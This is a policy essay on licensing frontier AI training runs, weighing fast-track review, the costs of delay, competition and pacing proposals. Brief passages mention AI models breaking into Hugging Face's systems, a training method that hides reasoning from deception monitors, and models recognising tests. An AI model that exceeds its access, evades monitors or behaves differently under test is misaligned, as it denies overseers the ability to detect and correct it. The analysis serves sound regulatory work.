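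This wouldn't fully protect a developer from a government that controlled both the regulator and the higher body and wanted to stop the run. The court could order a proper decision, but judges probably shouldn't approve a training plan themselves. Deemed approval would protect the developer better in that case, but it would also let runs start unreviewed whenever an honest regulator fell behind. With five to ten frontier developers, a legislature can afford to hire enough reviewers to make long delays rare, and a missed deadline would then be much more suspicious than at an agency with a permanent backlog.

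## Can some applications be reviewed faster safely?

A regulator would miss fewer deadlines if it could decide some applications with less work. Many agencies have a fast track, which gives applications that meet set conditions a shorter deadline or a lighter review. Fast tracks save time in different ways, some safer than others.

| How the regulator saves time | Example | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
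| Moves an application up the queue | FDA priority review | Other applicants wait longer |
| Reads parts of the application as they arrive | FDA "fast track" status | Later parts may change the meaning of earlier ones |
| Accepts less evidence | FDA accelerated approval | The product may turn out not to work |
| Relies on an earlier approval | Clearance of medical devices by likeness | Small differences add up |
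| Relies on another country's review | Project Orbis, for cancer drugs | Countries may share a mistake |

### Expedited drug reviews

In 2025, 33 of the 46 novel drugs that the FDA's drug centre approved used at least one expedited route, according to the FDA's *Advancing Health Through Innovation*. Priority review, which 21 of them received, holds a drug to the same standard as any other, so the agency saves time mainly by starting work on it sooner.

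Eighteen drugs had the FDA's "fast track" status, which let their makers talk to reviewers more often and submit sections of the application as they finished them. Fifteen were "breakthrough" therapies, which get the same benefits plus intensive advice from the FDA, including its senior managers, during development. That advice can prevent a badly designed trial, which would delay the drug far more than a slow review.

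Under accelerated approval, the FDA accepts early signs of a benefit, such as a shrinking tumour, and the company must confirm the benefit in later studies. If those studies fail, the FDA can withdraw the drug. Eleven drugs received accelerated approval. The first treatment for Barth syndrome, a life-threatening genetic disease, reached patients this way.

Researchers found that drugs approved through expedited routes between 1997 and 2014 had a 38% higher rate of later safety-label changes than other drugs. The consumer group CSPI (2026) cites this as a warning about speed. But the figure combines routes that save time in different ways, and expedited drugs often treat serious diseases for which the FDA may accept more uncertainty, so we can't tell from it which shortcut, if any, caused the additional label changes.

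Moving an application up the queue doesn't reduce scrutiny, but it makes other applicants wait longer. The earlier queueing example had 20 training applications a year, three review teams and six weeks of work on each application. The next table shows the average wait for a review team in that example if the regulator always takes priority applications first.

| Share of applications with priority | Wait with priority | Wait without priority |
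|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 5.2 weeks |
| 25% | 1.5 weeks | 6.4 weeks |
| 50% | 1.9 weeks | 8.4 weeks |
| 75% | 2.8 weeks | 12.2 weeks |

The average wait across all applicants is 5.2 weeks in every row. If the regulator could review half the applications properly in three weeks each, the average wait would fall to a little over one week, even for applicants who needed a full review. A fast track can therefore help everyone if it removes unnecessary work, but one that only changes the order of review makes some applicants wait longer so that others can go sooner.

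### The one-to-two-month drug vouchers

In June 2025, the FDA announced a faster route for drugs that served "national priorities", aiming to decide in one to two months instead of the usual 10 to 12. The agency would talk to companies before they applied, read applications in parts, and have senior officials discuss them with the reviewers. According to the FDA's *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program*, the legal standard for approval stayed the same and the usual FDA centre still made the decision.

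By November 2026, the FDA had awarded 22 vouchers and approved 12 of the drugs that received them, several at least eight months sooner than usual, according to McGovern (2026) in *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program*. The approved drugs included the first gene therapy for genetic hearing loss.

It is harder to say whether the FDA met its target. CSPI found that the first seven approvals came an average of 102 days after the voucher, with a range of 3 to 189 days. Two more in July came 210 and 237 days after, raising the average to 129 days. But a company can receive a voucher before it finishes its application, so these figures don't measure how long the review took. CSPI has asked the FDA to publish the time from filing to decision for each drug.

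The advertised period also left out some of the process. In February 2026, the FDA described about 60 days of work before submission, 14 to 21 days for a completeness check and 30 to 60 days of review, for a total of 104 to 141 days. An AI regulator that advertised a 30-day fast track could similarly require months of preparation.

The short reviews took staff away from other work. According to news reports cited by CSPI, the FDA's dermatology division had to work exclusively on one voucher drug, bitopertin, and still asked for more time. Peter Stein, who used to run the FDA's Office of New Drugs, said the timeline was almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers", according to RAPS's *DIA*.

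Reuters reported in November that the FDA had shelved the programme, but the health department denies this. According to McGovern's account of the Reuters report, the agency has awarded no vouchers since its commissioner, Marty Makary, left in May. Career scientists now oversee the timetable for the nine drugs still in the programme. One voucher drug, daraxonrasib for pancreatic cancer, won approval without going before the programme's senior panel, on a timeline typical of breakthrough cancer drugs, so the older routes seem to have been fast enough for that drug at least.

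### Medical devices cleared by likeness

Most medical devices that need FDA review reach the American market through a process called 510(k). The company has to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to an existing one, known as the predicate. The riskiest devices are supposed to go through premarket approval, which requires evidence about the device itself.

The recall record can make either route look worse. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices Undergoing US Food and Drug Administration* compares devices that went through the two routes from 2008 to 2017:

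| | Cleared by likeness | Premarket approval |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the 5,362 recalls | 97.3% | 2.7% |
| Chance of a recall within nine years | 12.6% | 32.0% |
| Chance of a recall in the most serious class | 0.9% | 5.8% |

Devices cleared for their similarity to existing devices account for nearly all recalls because there are so many more of them. Devices with premarket approval are more dangerous to begin with, so they are recalled at a higher rate. Neither comparison shows how a particular device would have done under the other type of review.

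For ordinary products, serious failures seem rare. Dhawan, Boric and colleagues (2026) found in *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices* that companies recalled 197 of 3,194 devices cleared by likeness, and only 11 of those recalls were in the most serious class. But risky products can also get the easier review. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States* describes a study of 113 of the most serious recalls from 2005 to 2009. Eighty involved devices cleared by likeness, and 13 of those were in the high-risk class that was meant to get full review.

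Another danger is "predicate creep", in which small differences between each device and its predicate can add up until the newest device has little in common with the original. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* links this to the failures of metal-on-metal hip implants and surgical mesh.

In some cases there was little evidence at the start of the chain either. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* traced 11 meshes that had each led to more than 100 later devices. Two predated the 1976 device law, so the FDA's website had no safety information about them. Six lacked the public summary that the law requires. The other three had summaries that mentioned laboratory tests without giving details and included no clinical data. Reviewers could have carefully compared each new mesh with the previous one and still had very little reason to think it was safe.

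Premarket approval doesn't fully solve this, because companies keep changing devices afterwards. *Risk of Recall Associated With Modifications to High-risk Medical Devices* found that each additional approved modification per year was associated with a 28% higher risk of recall. Frequent changes may cause faults, or companies may make more changes to devices that already have problems.

### Relying on another authority

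In Project Orbis, regulators in several countries review a cancer drug at the same time and share their work, but each makes its own decision. CSPI lists two voucher drugs that were also in Orbis. The FDA approved them 80 and 112 days after awarding the vouchers. Both drugs also had priority and breakthrough status, so their approval times are weak evidence of the effect of joint review.

Joint review probably helps most in countries where companies would otherwise apply later. Of the 46 novel drugs the FDA approved in 2025, 32 had no earlier foreign approval for it to rely on. The United States would often be in the same position with AI, since most frontier developers are American. A country such as Britain could accept CAISI's inspection of a data centre and spend its own time testing the developer's previous model.

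Relying on another regulator's review saves time, but an independent second review sometimes catches what the first one missed. If the FDA had trusted other countries' judgement of thalidomide, for example, Americans could have bought it too. For a training run, regulators should share test results and inspection reports freely, but at least two teams should read the safety argument separately.

A government can also move approval to a different domestic agency. In May 2025, President Trump ordered the Energy Department to authorise three advanced reactors, with the goal of each reaching criticality (a stable nuclear chain reaction) by 4 July 2026. Two reactors in the department's pilot programme reached it earlier in June 2026, and the third, Deployable Energy's Unity, did so on 30 June, according to the Department of Energy (2026).

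Unity came through a successor scheme, the Nuclear Energy Launch Pad. But another reactor from the pilot programme itself, Aalo-X, reached criticality early on 4 July, according to a later Department of Energy announcement (2026). The department therefore met its goal without counting Unity. The whole effort took a little over 13 months, less than the Nuclear Regulatory Commission took for any of its three construction permits in 2026.

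The comparison is too favourable to the Energy Department, because it was authorising much smaller experiments. Unity and Aalo-X ran at "zero power", meaning a chain reaction that produces almost no heat. Acharya and Tamborrino (2026), in *Trump DOE hits its target on small nuclear reactors*, report that it could be years before small reactors supply a meaningful amount of electricity. The department was also promoting the reactors it authorised, and was working to a deadline set by the president.

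The pilot programme is still a useful example of speeding up review by permitting less. An AI regulator could quickly approve a small experiment with a new training method, in a secure data centre and with a fixed limit on computation, and take longer to review the full training run.

### Four shorter routes for training runs

Under a standing licence, a regulator would inspect a developer's security, monitoring and stopping rules, then let it start runs within agreed limits without a new application each time. This resembles bank supervision more than drug approval. Carpenter and Ezell note that American regulators collect hundreds or thousands of indicators from each bank every quarter, and that government agencies employed over 60,000 bank examiners in 2022. Supervising AI developers this way would take a lot of work, but most of it would happen during training rather than while the developer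 waited for approval.

A few training runs without a disaster are weak evidence that a developer's next run will be safe. If every run has the same chance p of causing a disaster, the chance of n runs in a row without one is (1 − p)^n. Five clean runs would rule out, with 95% confidence, only values of p above 45%, and ten only values above 26%. The true chance is presumably far lower, but so few runs can't establish that. A developer's record is much better evidence about conduct the regulator can observe many times during each run, such as whether the developer reports test results honestly and stops when it said it would.

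A review of differences would work like medical device clearance. The developer would describe what had changed since an approved run, and reviewers would examine only those changes and their effects. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that a model with nearly the same design and data as an existing one might not need to count as new. But reviewers would need to examine later training and the tools around the model as well as the pretraining plan.

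A developer could also seek approval for a planned series, such as one pretraining run followed by four rounds of post-training. In the earlier example, where five developers also needed licences for post-training, approving one series per developer would cut applications from 24 a year to five, plus any requests to change the plan. But by the last round, the evidence used for the approval could be nearly a year old, so the approval should require tests of each model before the next round begins.

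The simplest option is to exempt runs below a threshold. This would spare universities and small companies a review and let the regulator concentrate on the largest runs. But a threshold based on computation has to fall over time. If algorithms improve threefold a year, then in two years a developer will be able to do with 10^26 operations what would take 9 × 10^26 today. The threshold should also count linked runs together, so that developers can't avoid review by splitting up a large one. Even then, a small but capable model like o1-mini could fall below it.

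### A larger run with a new method

Suppose a regulator has fully reviewed a training run of 2 × 10^27 operations, and tests of the finished model went well. Six months later, the developer applies for a run of 4 × 10^27 in the same data centre, with the same staff and stopping rules. Algorithms have become about 1.7 times as efficient in the meantime, so the new run's effective computation is about 3.5 times the old run's.

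The developer also wants to change its post-training. The old model worked through problems in readable text, which monitoring software searched for signs of deception. The new method trains the model to reason in its internal numbers instead, which is faster but leaves almost no text to search.

| Evidence from the last run | Does it apply to the new run? |
|---|---|
| The data centre was secure | Mostly, after a check for changes, though thieves would have more to gain |
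| Abilities grew steadily with computation | Partly, because the new method might break the trend |
| The model failed at the most dangerous tasks | No, because a stronger model might succeed |
| Monitoring found no deception | No, because the software would have almost nothing to read |
| The developer obeyed its stopping rules | Yes, but the rules may depend on tests that no longer work |

Similarity to the last training run is evidence of safety only if the reason that run was safe still applies. If the old model was safe because it wasn't capable enough to do much harm, using more computation weakens that evidence, even if nothing else changes. If the old model was safe because people could monitor its reasoning, a new method that prevents monitoring removes that protection, even with the same amount of computation. A form that recorded only the percentage of training code changed could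 miss both problems.

If the developer were only adding computation, reviewers might finish in about six weeks, the low estimate for a known developer. But the new method needs an experiment. The developer could train two small models, one with the old method and one with the new, deliberately introduce the same known bad behavior in both, and check whether its other safeguards catch it. If that took three weeks longer than the usual technical checks, the ordinary 13-week review would take 16 weeks. A good result would be useful evidence, but small models might not behave like the large one.

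The regulator could avoid most of the delay by splitting the application. It could approve pretraining after six weeks and forbid the new method until the longer review ended in week 16. Five months of pretraining would last until about week 28, so the developer would lose six weeks instead of 16. If the regulator refused the new method, the developer could still finish the model with the old one. Splitting wouldn't work if the new method affected pretraining too.

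Predicate creep could still undermine this approach over several runs. Suppose the developer doubles its computation every six months and algorithms keep improving at the same rate. Each run then looks like a 3.5-fold step from the last, but after four steps the latest run is equivalent to 144 times the computation of the one the regulator fully reviewed. Reviewers should therefore compare each run with both its immediate predecessor and the last fully reviewed run, and require a new full review once the gap from the latter reaches a set size.

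### Favouritism and routine exceptions

Fast tracks tend to favour established companies because a newcomer has no record or earlier run to point to. By the earlier estimates, a newcomer would already wait five weeks longer than a known developer for an ordinary review. If the known developer got a six-week fast track, the gap would widen to 12 weeks, which is longer than a typical release cycle. Smith, who favours licensing, warns that overly complex rules could lock in the dominance of a few powerful companies.

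A regulator can reduce this advantage by basing the fast track on things it can check rather than on a company's age. A newcomer could rent an approved data centre and have its monitoring inspected before applying. Shorter reviews for other developers would also help the newcomer if they freed up staff, but not if they merely moved those developers ahead of it in the queue.

Political pressure is harder to deal with. According to CSPI, 10 of the 22 drug vouchers went to companies that had made pricing deals with the White House, and the group could find no stated reason for 13 of the awards. The FDA published its selection guidance only after choosing 18 of the drugs. In April 2026, President Trump ordered the agency to give vouchers to suitable psychedelic drugs, and it awarded three within six days. The American Action Forum's *Assessing the FDA's Commissioner's National Priority Voucher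 Program* reports concern that the vouchers could be a "lucrative gift" to favoured companies.

CSPI opposes the programme, and large drug companies might have received both pricing deals and vouchers anyway. The drugs still had to meet the FDA's usual standard. But the official criteria included affordability and domestic manufacturing, neither of which makes a drug easier to review safely. In the FDA's announcement of the second batch, Makary said that recipients had agreed to lower prices, move production to the US or meet a health need.

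An AI regulator could face similar requests to speed up the review of a run because the developer was building data centres at home or offering its models cheaply to the government. Congress set explicit eligibility rules for the FDA's older priority programmes. A statute for AI could base eligibility only on facts about risk, leave the decision to career staff, and require the regulator to publish its reason each time it grants a faster review. These rules wouldn't stop a determined president, but they would make favouritism easier to spot and challenge in court.

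The fast track can also become the normal route. Among novel drugs, 72% now use an expedited programme. The imbalance is even greater for devices. From 2003 to 2007, the FDA reviewed 13,199 submissions for low- and medium-risk devices based on their similarity to existing devices, but only 217 original applications for premarket approval.

Reviewing only the differences from an earlier product is reasonable for medical devices, because a new thermometer doesn't need a full clinical trial. But almost every frontier training run follows an earlier one by the same developer, so full reviews would nearly disappear if every follow-up qualified for this shorter review.

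As a safeguard, the regulator could choose some eligible applications at random for full review. If 10 runs a year qualified and it picked two, the developers of those two would wait about seven weeks longer than the rest. The regulator would find out what its shorter review was missing, which it can't learn from the device recall figures because riskier devices went through the fuller review. With only two a year, it would learn slowly, but a single serious problem that the shorter review would have missed could justify tightening the rules.

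## What does delay cost, and what does it buy?

If a regulator picked a developer's run for a full review, as in the random checks just described, the developer would wait about seven weeks longer. It couldn't use its expensive computers as planned, the public would get the benefits of the new model later, and the developer or its country might fall behind a rival. These losses only partly overlap. For example, when a customer buys from a rival during the wait, the developer loses a sale but the public loses very little.

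### The developer's costs

Suppose a developer has set aside 100,000 accelerators, the specialised chips used for training, at an assumed cost of $3 each per hour. If they all sit idle, the developer loses 100,000 × 24 × $3 = $7.2 million a day, or about $50 million a week. The loss is proportional to both the number of chips and the hourly price. For the same 100,000 chips, it would be $4.8 million a day at $2 an hour and $12 million at $5.

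At $3 per chip-hour, idle chips would cost $655 million over an ordinary 13-week review. A well-prepared developer should lose much less, because its chips can do other work. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give the example of an AI company that uses 64% of its computing power for capability research and 19% for serving customers. Under their proposal, capability research would fall to 19% and serving customers would rise to 51%, while the idle share would stay at 7%. But the company might have to cut its prices to sell that much more computing power.

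Review can also overlap with preparation. The next table shows the cost of a 13-week review if the developer applies eight weeks before its chips are free and other work recovers 70% of the chips' cost. The eight weeks and the 70% are invented figures.

| | Chips sit idle | Other work recovers 70% |
|---|---|---|
| No overlap (13 weeks of waiting) | $655 million | $197 million |
| Eight weeks of overlap (5 weeks of waiting) | $252 million | $76 million |

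The lowest figure is about 12% of the highest, though applying early means relying on older evidence.

Staff cost far less than chips. Even if each researcher costs $1 million a year, 100 of them cost about $2 million a week, and they can keep working during the review.

Lost sales could cost more than either. The developer can still sell its existing models, so it loses only the extra profit the new one would have brought. But seven weeks is most of a release cycle, and customers who switch to a rival may not come back.

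### Falling behind a rival

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as calling a six-week delay "very substantial" for a frontier developer. He says American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

A developer that waits alone loses ground to its competitors, but it loses almost none if they all wait equally long. Each company therefore has a reason to support a rule for everyone while refusing to slow down by itself.

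*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two profit-maximising firms. At every moment, each firm chooses a speed between a complete pause and a flat-out race, while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Even if safety research moves almost as fast as the firms can, racing can remain an equilibrium, meaning neither firm gains by slowing down while the other races.

A training licence could therefore put American developers at less of a competitive disadvantage than a voluntary pause would, as long as they all waited about equally long. It would help them less against a foreign developer that didn't need a licence.

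*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that the United States has room to slow down because it has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. With more chips, American companies can run more experiments and more AI researchers at once, and can put more AI workers into the economy or the armed forces. Parrack adds that this advantage could fail if China pooled its computing power while American companies kept theirs separate, or if American export controls stopped working.

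American developers with a lead of 6 to 12 months could wait three months once and still be ahead of Chinese developers. They might not stay ahead if they had to wait three months before every run and Chinese developers did not, although they could do other work during most of the later waits.

### What the public loses: evidence from drugs

Since the 1970s, economists have studied what the public loses when new drugs are delayed. In 1973, Sam Peltzman examined the 1962 law that made companies prove their drugs worked. The average number of drugs with a new active chemical reaching the American market fell from 42 a year between 1951 and 1962 to 16 a year between 1963 and 1970.

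Peltzman estimated what the missing drugs would have been worth to patients and compared this with what patients had lost to useless or unsafe drugs before the law. He concluded that the law had cost consumers much more than it had saved them. Other critics complained of a "drug lag", in which Americans waited longer for new medicines.

The number of new drugs might have fallen without the law, because companies had already made many of the easier discoveries. Two years after Peltzman's study, McGuire, Nelson and Spavins published a comment on it, *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1975). Other economists compared the United States with Britain, because British companies had access to similar science but weren't subject to the American law.

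The political scientist David Seidman describes the policy community's response to these cost-benefit studies as "exceedingly chilly". He points out that nobody knows the risks or benefits precisely, and that the balance depends on values that people may not share.

The drug-lag studies are also a poor guide to the losses caused by review itself, because much of the delay probably came from the extra trials that the 1962 law required. For AI, they are better evidence about the losses from requiring new experiments than about the losses from a 13-week review.

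*Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2008) comes closer to the question by estimating what faster drug reviews were worth after the 1992 user-fee law, which sped them up without changing what a company had to prove. The study used drug sales, review times and safety withdrawals, and put the gain at $14 billion to $31 billion, shared between patients and drug companies. It converted this into the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life.

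They also estimated that unsafe drugs had caused the loss of at most about 56,000 years of life. They called this an extreme upper bound, because they had attributed the harm from every withdrawn drug to the law and assumed that those drugs helped nobody. By these figures, faster review gained at least two and a half times as much life as it lost.

But the estimate of harm relied on reports that patients, doctors and companies had chosen to send to the FDA, and most side effects are never reported to it. The estimate included only 1,349 deaths from Vioxx, an arthritis drug that Merck withdrew in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks. David Graham, a drug-safety official at the FDA, and his colleagues had used the medical records of patients in California to estimate how many Americans Vioxx had harmed. Their figures imply between 38,720 and 61,600 deaths. Philipson and colleagues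 assumed that each death meant 16.2 lost years of life. On that assumption, Vioxx alone would have taken between 627,000 and 998,000 years of life, at least twice the highest estimate of the years gained by faster review.

Another FDA official, Sandra Kweder, dismissed the higher death toll, saying it came from a model with too many assumptions. The FDA might also have approved Vioxx under the old, slower system, in which case faster review wasn't to blame. We therefore can't conclude that faster drug review did more harm than good. But one mistake about a widely used product can outweigh the benefits of years of quicker decisions, and a study that undercounts rare disasters will underestimate the harm from faster review.

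Delaying a drug and delaying an AI model also differ in the benefits they withhold. A patient waiting for a new drug may have no other treatment, but someone waiting for a new AI model can keep using the old one. The public loses only the new model's improvement over the old one, at least until a new model can do something valuable that no earlier model could.

### When is another week of review worth it?

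One more week of review is worthwhile if

p × Δ × H > C

where p is the chance that the planned run is dangerous, Δ is how much the extra week raises the chance of catching the danger, H is the harm that catching it would avoid, and C is the cost of the week.

Suppose p is 1%, the week adds 5 percentage points to the chance of catching the danger, and the harm would be $1 trillion. The expected gain is 0.01 × 0.05 × $1 trillion = $500 million, ten times the $50 million cost of the idle chips. If p is only 0.01%, the gain is $5 million, a tenth of the cost. The gain equals the cost when p is about 0.1%.

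The extra weeks also become less useful as the review goes on. Imagine that each week catches a fifth of the dangerous plans that reviewers would otherwise have missed. The first week then adds 20 percentage points, the second adds 16, and the tenth adds less than 3. With H still at $1 trillion, the regulator should stop when the next week would gain less than it costs:

| Chance that the run is dangerous | Worthwhile review if chips sit idle ($50 million a week) | Worthwhile review if other work recovers 70% ($15 million a week) |
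|---|---|---|
| 1% | 17 weeks | 22 weeks |
| 0.1% | 7 weeks | 12 weeks |
| 0.01% | none | 2 weeks |

The recommended review ranges from four months to none when estimates of the danger differ by a factor of a hundred. In the middle row of the table, it is several weeks longer if the developer can find other work for the chips. A regulator could therefore make longer reviews more affordable by giving developers a firm end date, so they can plan that work.

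The $1 trillion is as uncertain as the other numbers. At $10 million per life, it represents 100,000 deaths. A run that could kill billions of people would justify a long review even if the chance of that were tiny, provided the review could detect the problem.

If a model can recognise tests, another week of the same tests may leave Δ close to zero, and the week may not be worthwhile even if H is very large. The regulator should then spend the time on a better test or refuse the plan.

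More review can also produce false alarms. Suppose an extra week raises the chance of wrongly refusing a safe run by 1 percentage point, and a safe run is worth $10 billion to the developer and the public. In the 1% case, this adds an expected cost of about $99 million, but the week is still worthwhile. In the 0.1% case, where costs and benefits were nearly equal, the added cost makes the week a net loss.

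C should include the public's losses as well as the developer's, but not sales that move from one company to another, because society as a whole hasn't lost them. Congress might still count those sales as a cost to a constituent.

### What people can do with the time

Reviewers can use a delay to design better tests. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, models the value of such tests when an AI system's risk is unknown. In his model, a system with a 20% chance of causing catastrophe fails each test 20% of the time. Repeated tests can identify a very risky system, but they usually can't distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. Bostrom says testing still helps, but only if decision-makers are willing to change their plans in response, going ahead sooner when the results are good and waiting when they are bad.

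A delay gives other people time to prepare for what the next model might do. Software companies can fix security flaws before attackers have a better tool for finding them, and legislators can decide who is liable if something goes wrong. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that developers may need to slow down so that society has time to "harden" against new capabilities (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

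Waiting doesn't guarantee any of this. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) that companies needed to use the extra time for serious preventive controls, which still seemed to be missing. He also wanted slowdowns that outsiders could predict and verify.

Computing power may matter as much as time. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), the economist Li Gan models a developer that divides its chips among customers, capability research and safety research. In the model, moving chips from customers to safety research early on lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51% without delaying any new capability. If the starting risk is 25%, it falls to 14%.

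A more drastic strategy uses all the chips for safety research first, then resumes capability research at full speed. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) finds that this lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8%, while customers lose 13% of the AI services they would have had over five years. The 8% assumes that safety research is productive enough, and the 75% comes from fitting the model to a full-speed scenario. Neither is a tested forecast. But the comparison supports Adler's point, since most of the benefit comes from what the developer does while capability research is paused.

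Delay can also prolong existing dangers. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) includes a risk that accumulates each month people use a model of a given capability. At 1% a month, the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11%, over a year and about 3% over a 13-week review. The review adds that 3% only if the next model, or the defences people could build with it, would have removed the danger. If the next model would be more dangerous, waiting lowers the risk for those 13 weeks.

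### Anthropic's six-week delay

In November 2026, Anthropic postponed a frontier training run, which developers rarely do. It had planned to start pretraining its next model that month, but delayed the start by at least six weeks, to January. Amodei said the company wanted to improve its security and the model's alignment, and that no incident had prompted the decision (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

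Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from advancing the frontier to safety projects. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Amodei could extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with the progress by January.

Leaving 100,000 chips idle for six weeks would cost $302 million at $3 per chip per hour. Anthropic kept doing other research, so its chips presumably weren't idle. It had just raised $81 billion in a stock market flotation, as Ortutay notes, so it could afford this kind of delay much more easily than a small developer could.

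The delay may barely slow AI progress. Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting non-profit, modelled the delay and found that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. He thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is small because Anthropic's researchers can continue all their work except the large run. If algorithms improve threefold a year, for example, a run that starts six weeks late can use methods that are about 14% more efficient.

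A wait that slows research itself has a larger effect. Amodei has proposed that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to help build the next one, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. This rule differs from a training licence because the model already exists, and from a release review because it restricts use inside the company. The estimates below all come from the AI Futures Project's model, so they don't confirm one another. The second row is from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026).

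| What the wait postpones | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 60- to 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI that fully automates AI research (Lifland) | about 2 weeks | not given | about 2 months |
| Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) | 37 days | 126 days | not given |

A 60-day wait can delay superintelligence by more than 60 days because it applies to each new model. Research can continue during each wait because staff can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

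A training licence would fall between these cases. Unlike Anthropic's one-off delay, it would apply to every run, but developers could still use their latest models for research. The AI Futures Project's result suggests that such a licence would do little to slow the whole field. It also suggests that the public would lose little from a short review, because a wait that barely delays dangerous capabilities will barely delay useful ones too.

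The two to three days also don't measure what Anthropic gained. If Anthropic fixes a flaw that would have let someone steal the model's weights, the delay could be worthwhile even if it doesn't change the date of any new capability.

### Does delay store up a later jump?

If developers keep improving their algorithms and buying chips while they can't train, they may make unusually fast progress when they start again. People call this stored-up progress an overhang. Bostrom lists it among the ways a pause could backfire, because a sudden advance might be riskier than steady progress and would give society less practice with weaker systems.

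At METR's current rate, frontier time horizons grow about 1.6-fold over a release cycle of two and a half months. If a three-month review delayed the next model and research fully made up for the lost time, that model's time horizon would be about 2.9 times its predecessor's. This is an upper limit, since researchers learn from large runs and would probably not make up all the lost time without one.

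If every run waited three months for review, each model would come later, but the gap between one model and the next would return to normal after the first. Irregular delays are worse in this respect, because several developers might start larger runs at once when a long hold ended. A licence that approves a particular plan also limits the overhang, because the developer would have to tell the regulator if it wanted to add a new method during the wait.

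In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) prefers restricting a new model's use inside the company to delaying training, partly because delaying training would create an algorithmic overhang. Banning developers from training the next version until tests finish would also encourage them to submit fewer versions for testing. Neither objection removes the need to check a developer's security before the run starts.

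### How fast should AI develop?

Advocates of a halt argue that a mistake with superintelligence could kill everyone and that nobody yet knows how to build it safely. Scher and colleagues therefore propose an international agreement that would stop dangerous advances but let people keep using today's safe applications. Under that policy, licensing a frontier run with a three-month review deadline would be far too permissive.

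The AI Futures Project wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible to gain time and show China that the United States was serious, then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If negotiations failed, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing to China.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues for slower AI progress so that work on preventing the risks can keep up, even though he thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. He recalls that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He would let the government block training runs that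 posed an unacceptable risk, under a defined process that prevented arbitrary decisions.

Lifland and Amodei disagree mainly about how long it will take to make AI safe. According to Gould and Bostock, Amodei thinks even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks it will take many years to learn how to align superintelligence with high confidence. If Lifland is right, three months of review won't give researchers enough time, though it could still stop a badly secured run. If Amodei is right, repeated reviews could help modestly, alongside stronger measures to slow research.

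Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, thinks stopping and later resuming in a worse position would be a blunder, but he is more sympathetic to adjusting the speed as security and society's resilience change. He warns that people can easily support this idea without agreeing on how it would work, and that a rushed version would be badly flawed.

Bostrom makes the strongest case for speed. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure disease and ageing. In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left without it and 1,400 with it. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone immediately, building it raises life expectancy when

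(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%. This compares building superintelligence now with never building it. When Bostrom allows for waiting while safety improves, the best delay is usually a few years at most, and sometimes none if the initial risk is low.

His calculation counts only people alive now. Someone who also cares about all the generations that extinction would prevent should accept much less risk. He acknowledges this limit and says his results don't by themselves support any particular policy.

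Even by his standard, a short review can be worthwhile. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 15.5 million people die in 13 weeks, or roughly 0.2% of the world's population. If the review delayed superintelligence by the full 13 weeks, it would have to cut the chance that everyone dies by about 0.2 percentage points to offset those deaths. If it delayed superintelligence by only a few days, as the estimate for Anthropic suggests, a much smaller reduction would be enough.

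Bostrom is more worried about badly designed pauses. A pause that comes too early might seem pointless and make people less willing to pause later. Rules might produce paperwork without reducing danger, or a temporary halt might become permanent.

In many of the cases he models, Bostrom would reach the necessary capability quickly and then pause before full deployment, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He argues that researchers will learn fastest once they can study the actual system, especially in the first weeks or months. By this argument, governments should keep training reviews short and save most of the waiting for after training. That works only if the developer can keep the finished model contained, so it would have to fix any weakness in its data centre before the run starts.

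## Would delay move training to countries outside the regime?

If a developer had to wait three months before each run, it could train instead in a country that didn't require a licence. It wouldn't have to move its headquarters or most of its staff, because engineers can control a run over the internet. It would need a data centre with enough chips and power, and a host government that didn't interfere.

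### When moving pays

Call the countries that require a licence the members. Training outside them pays if

r × m × c > K + E

where r is the number of runs a year, m is the months each run would wait for review, c is the cost of a month's delay, K is the extra yearly cost of training abroad, and E is the yearly loss the developer expects in member countries, whether of sales, chips or staff.

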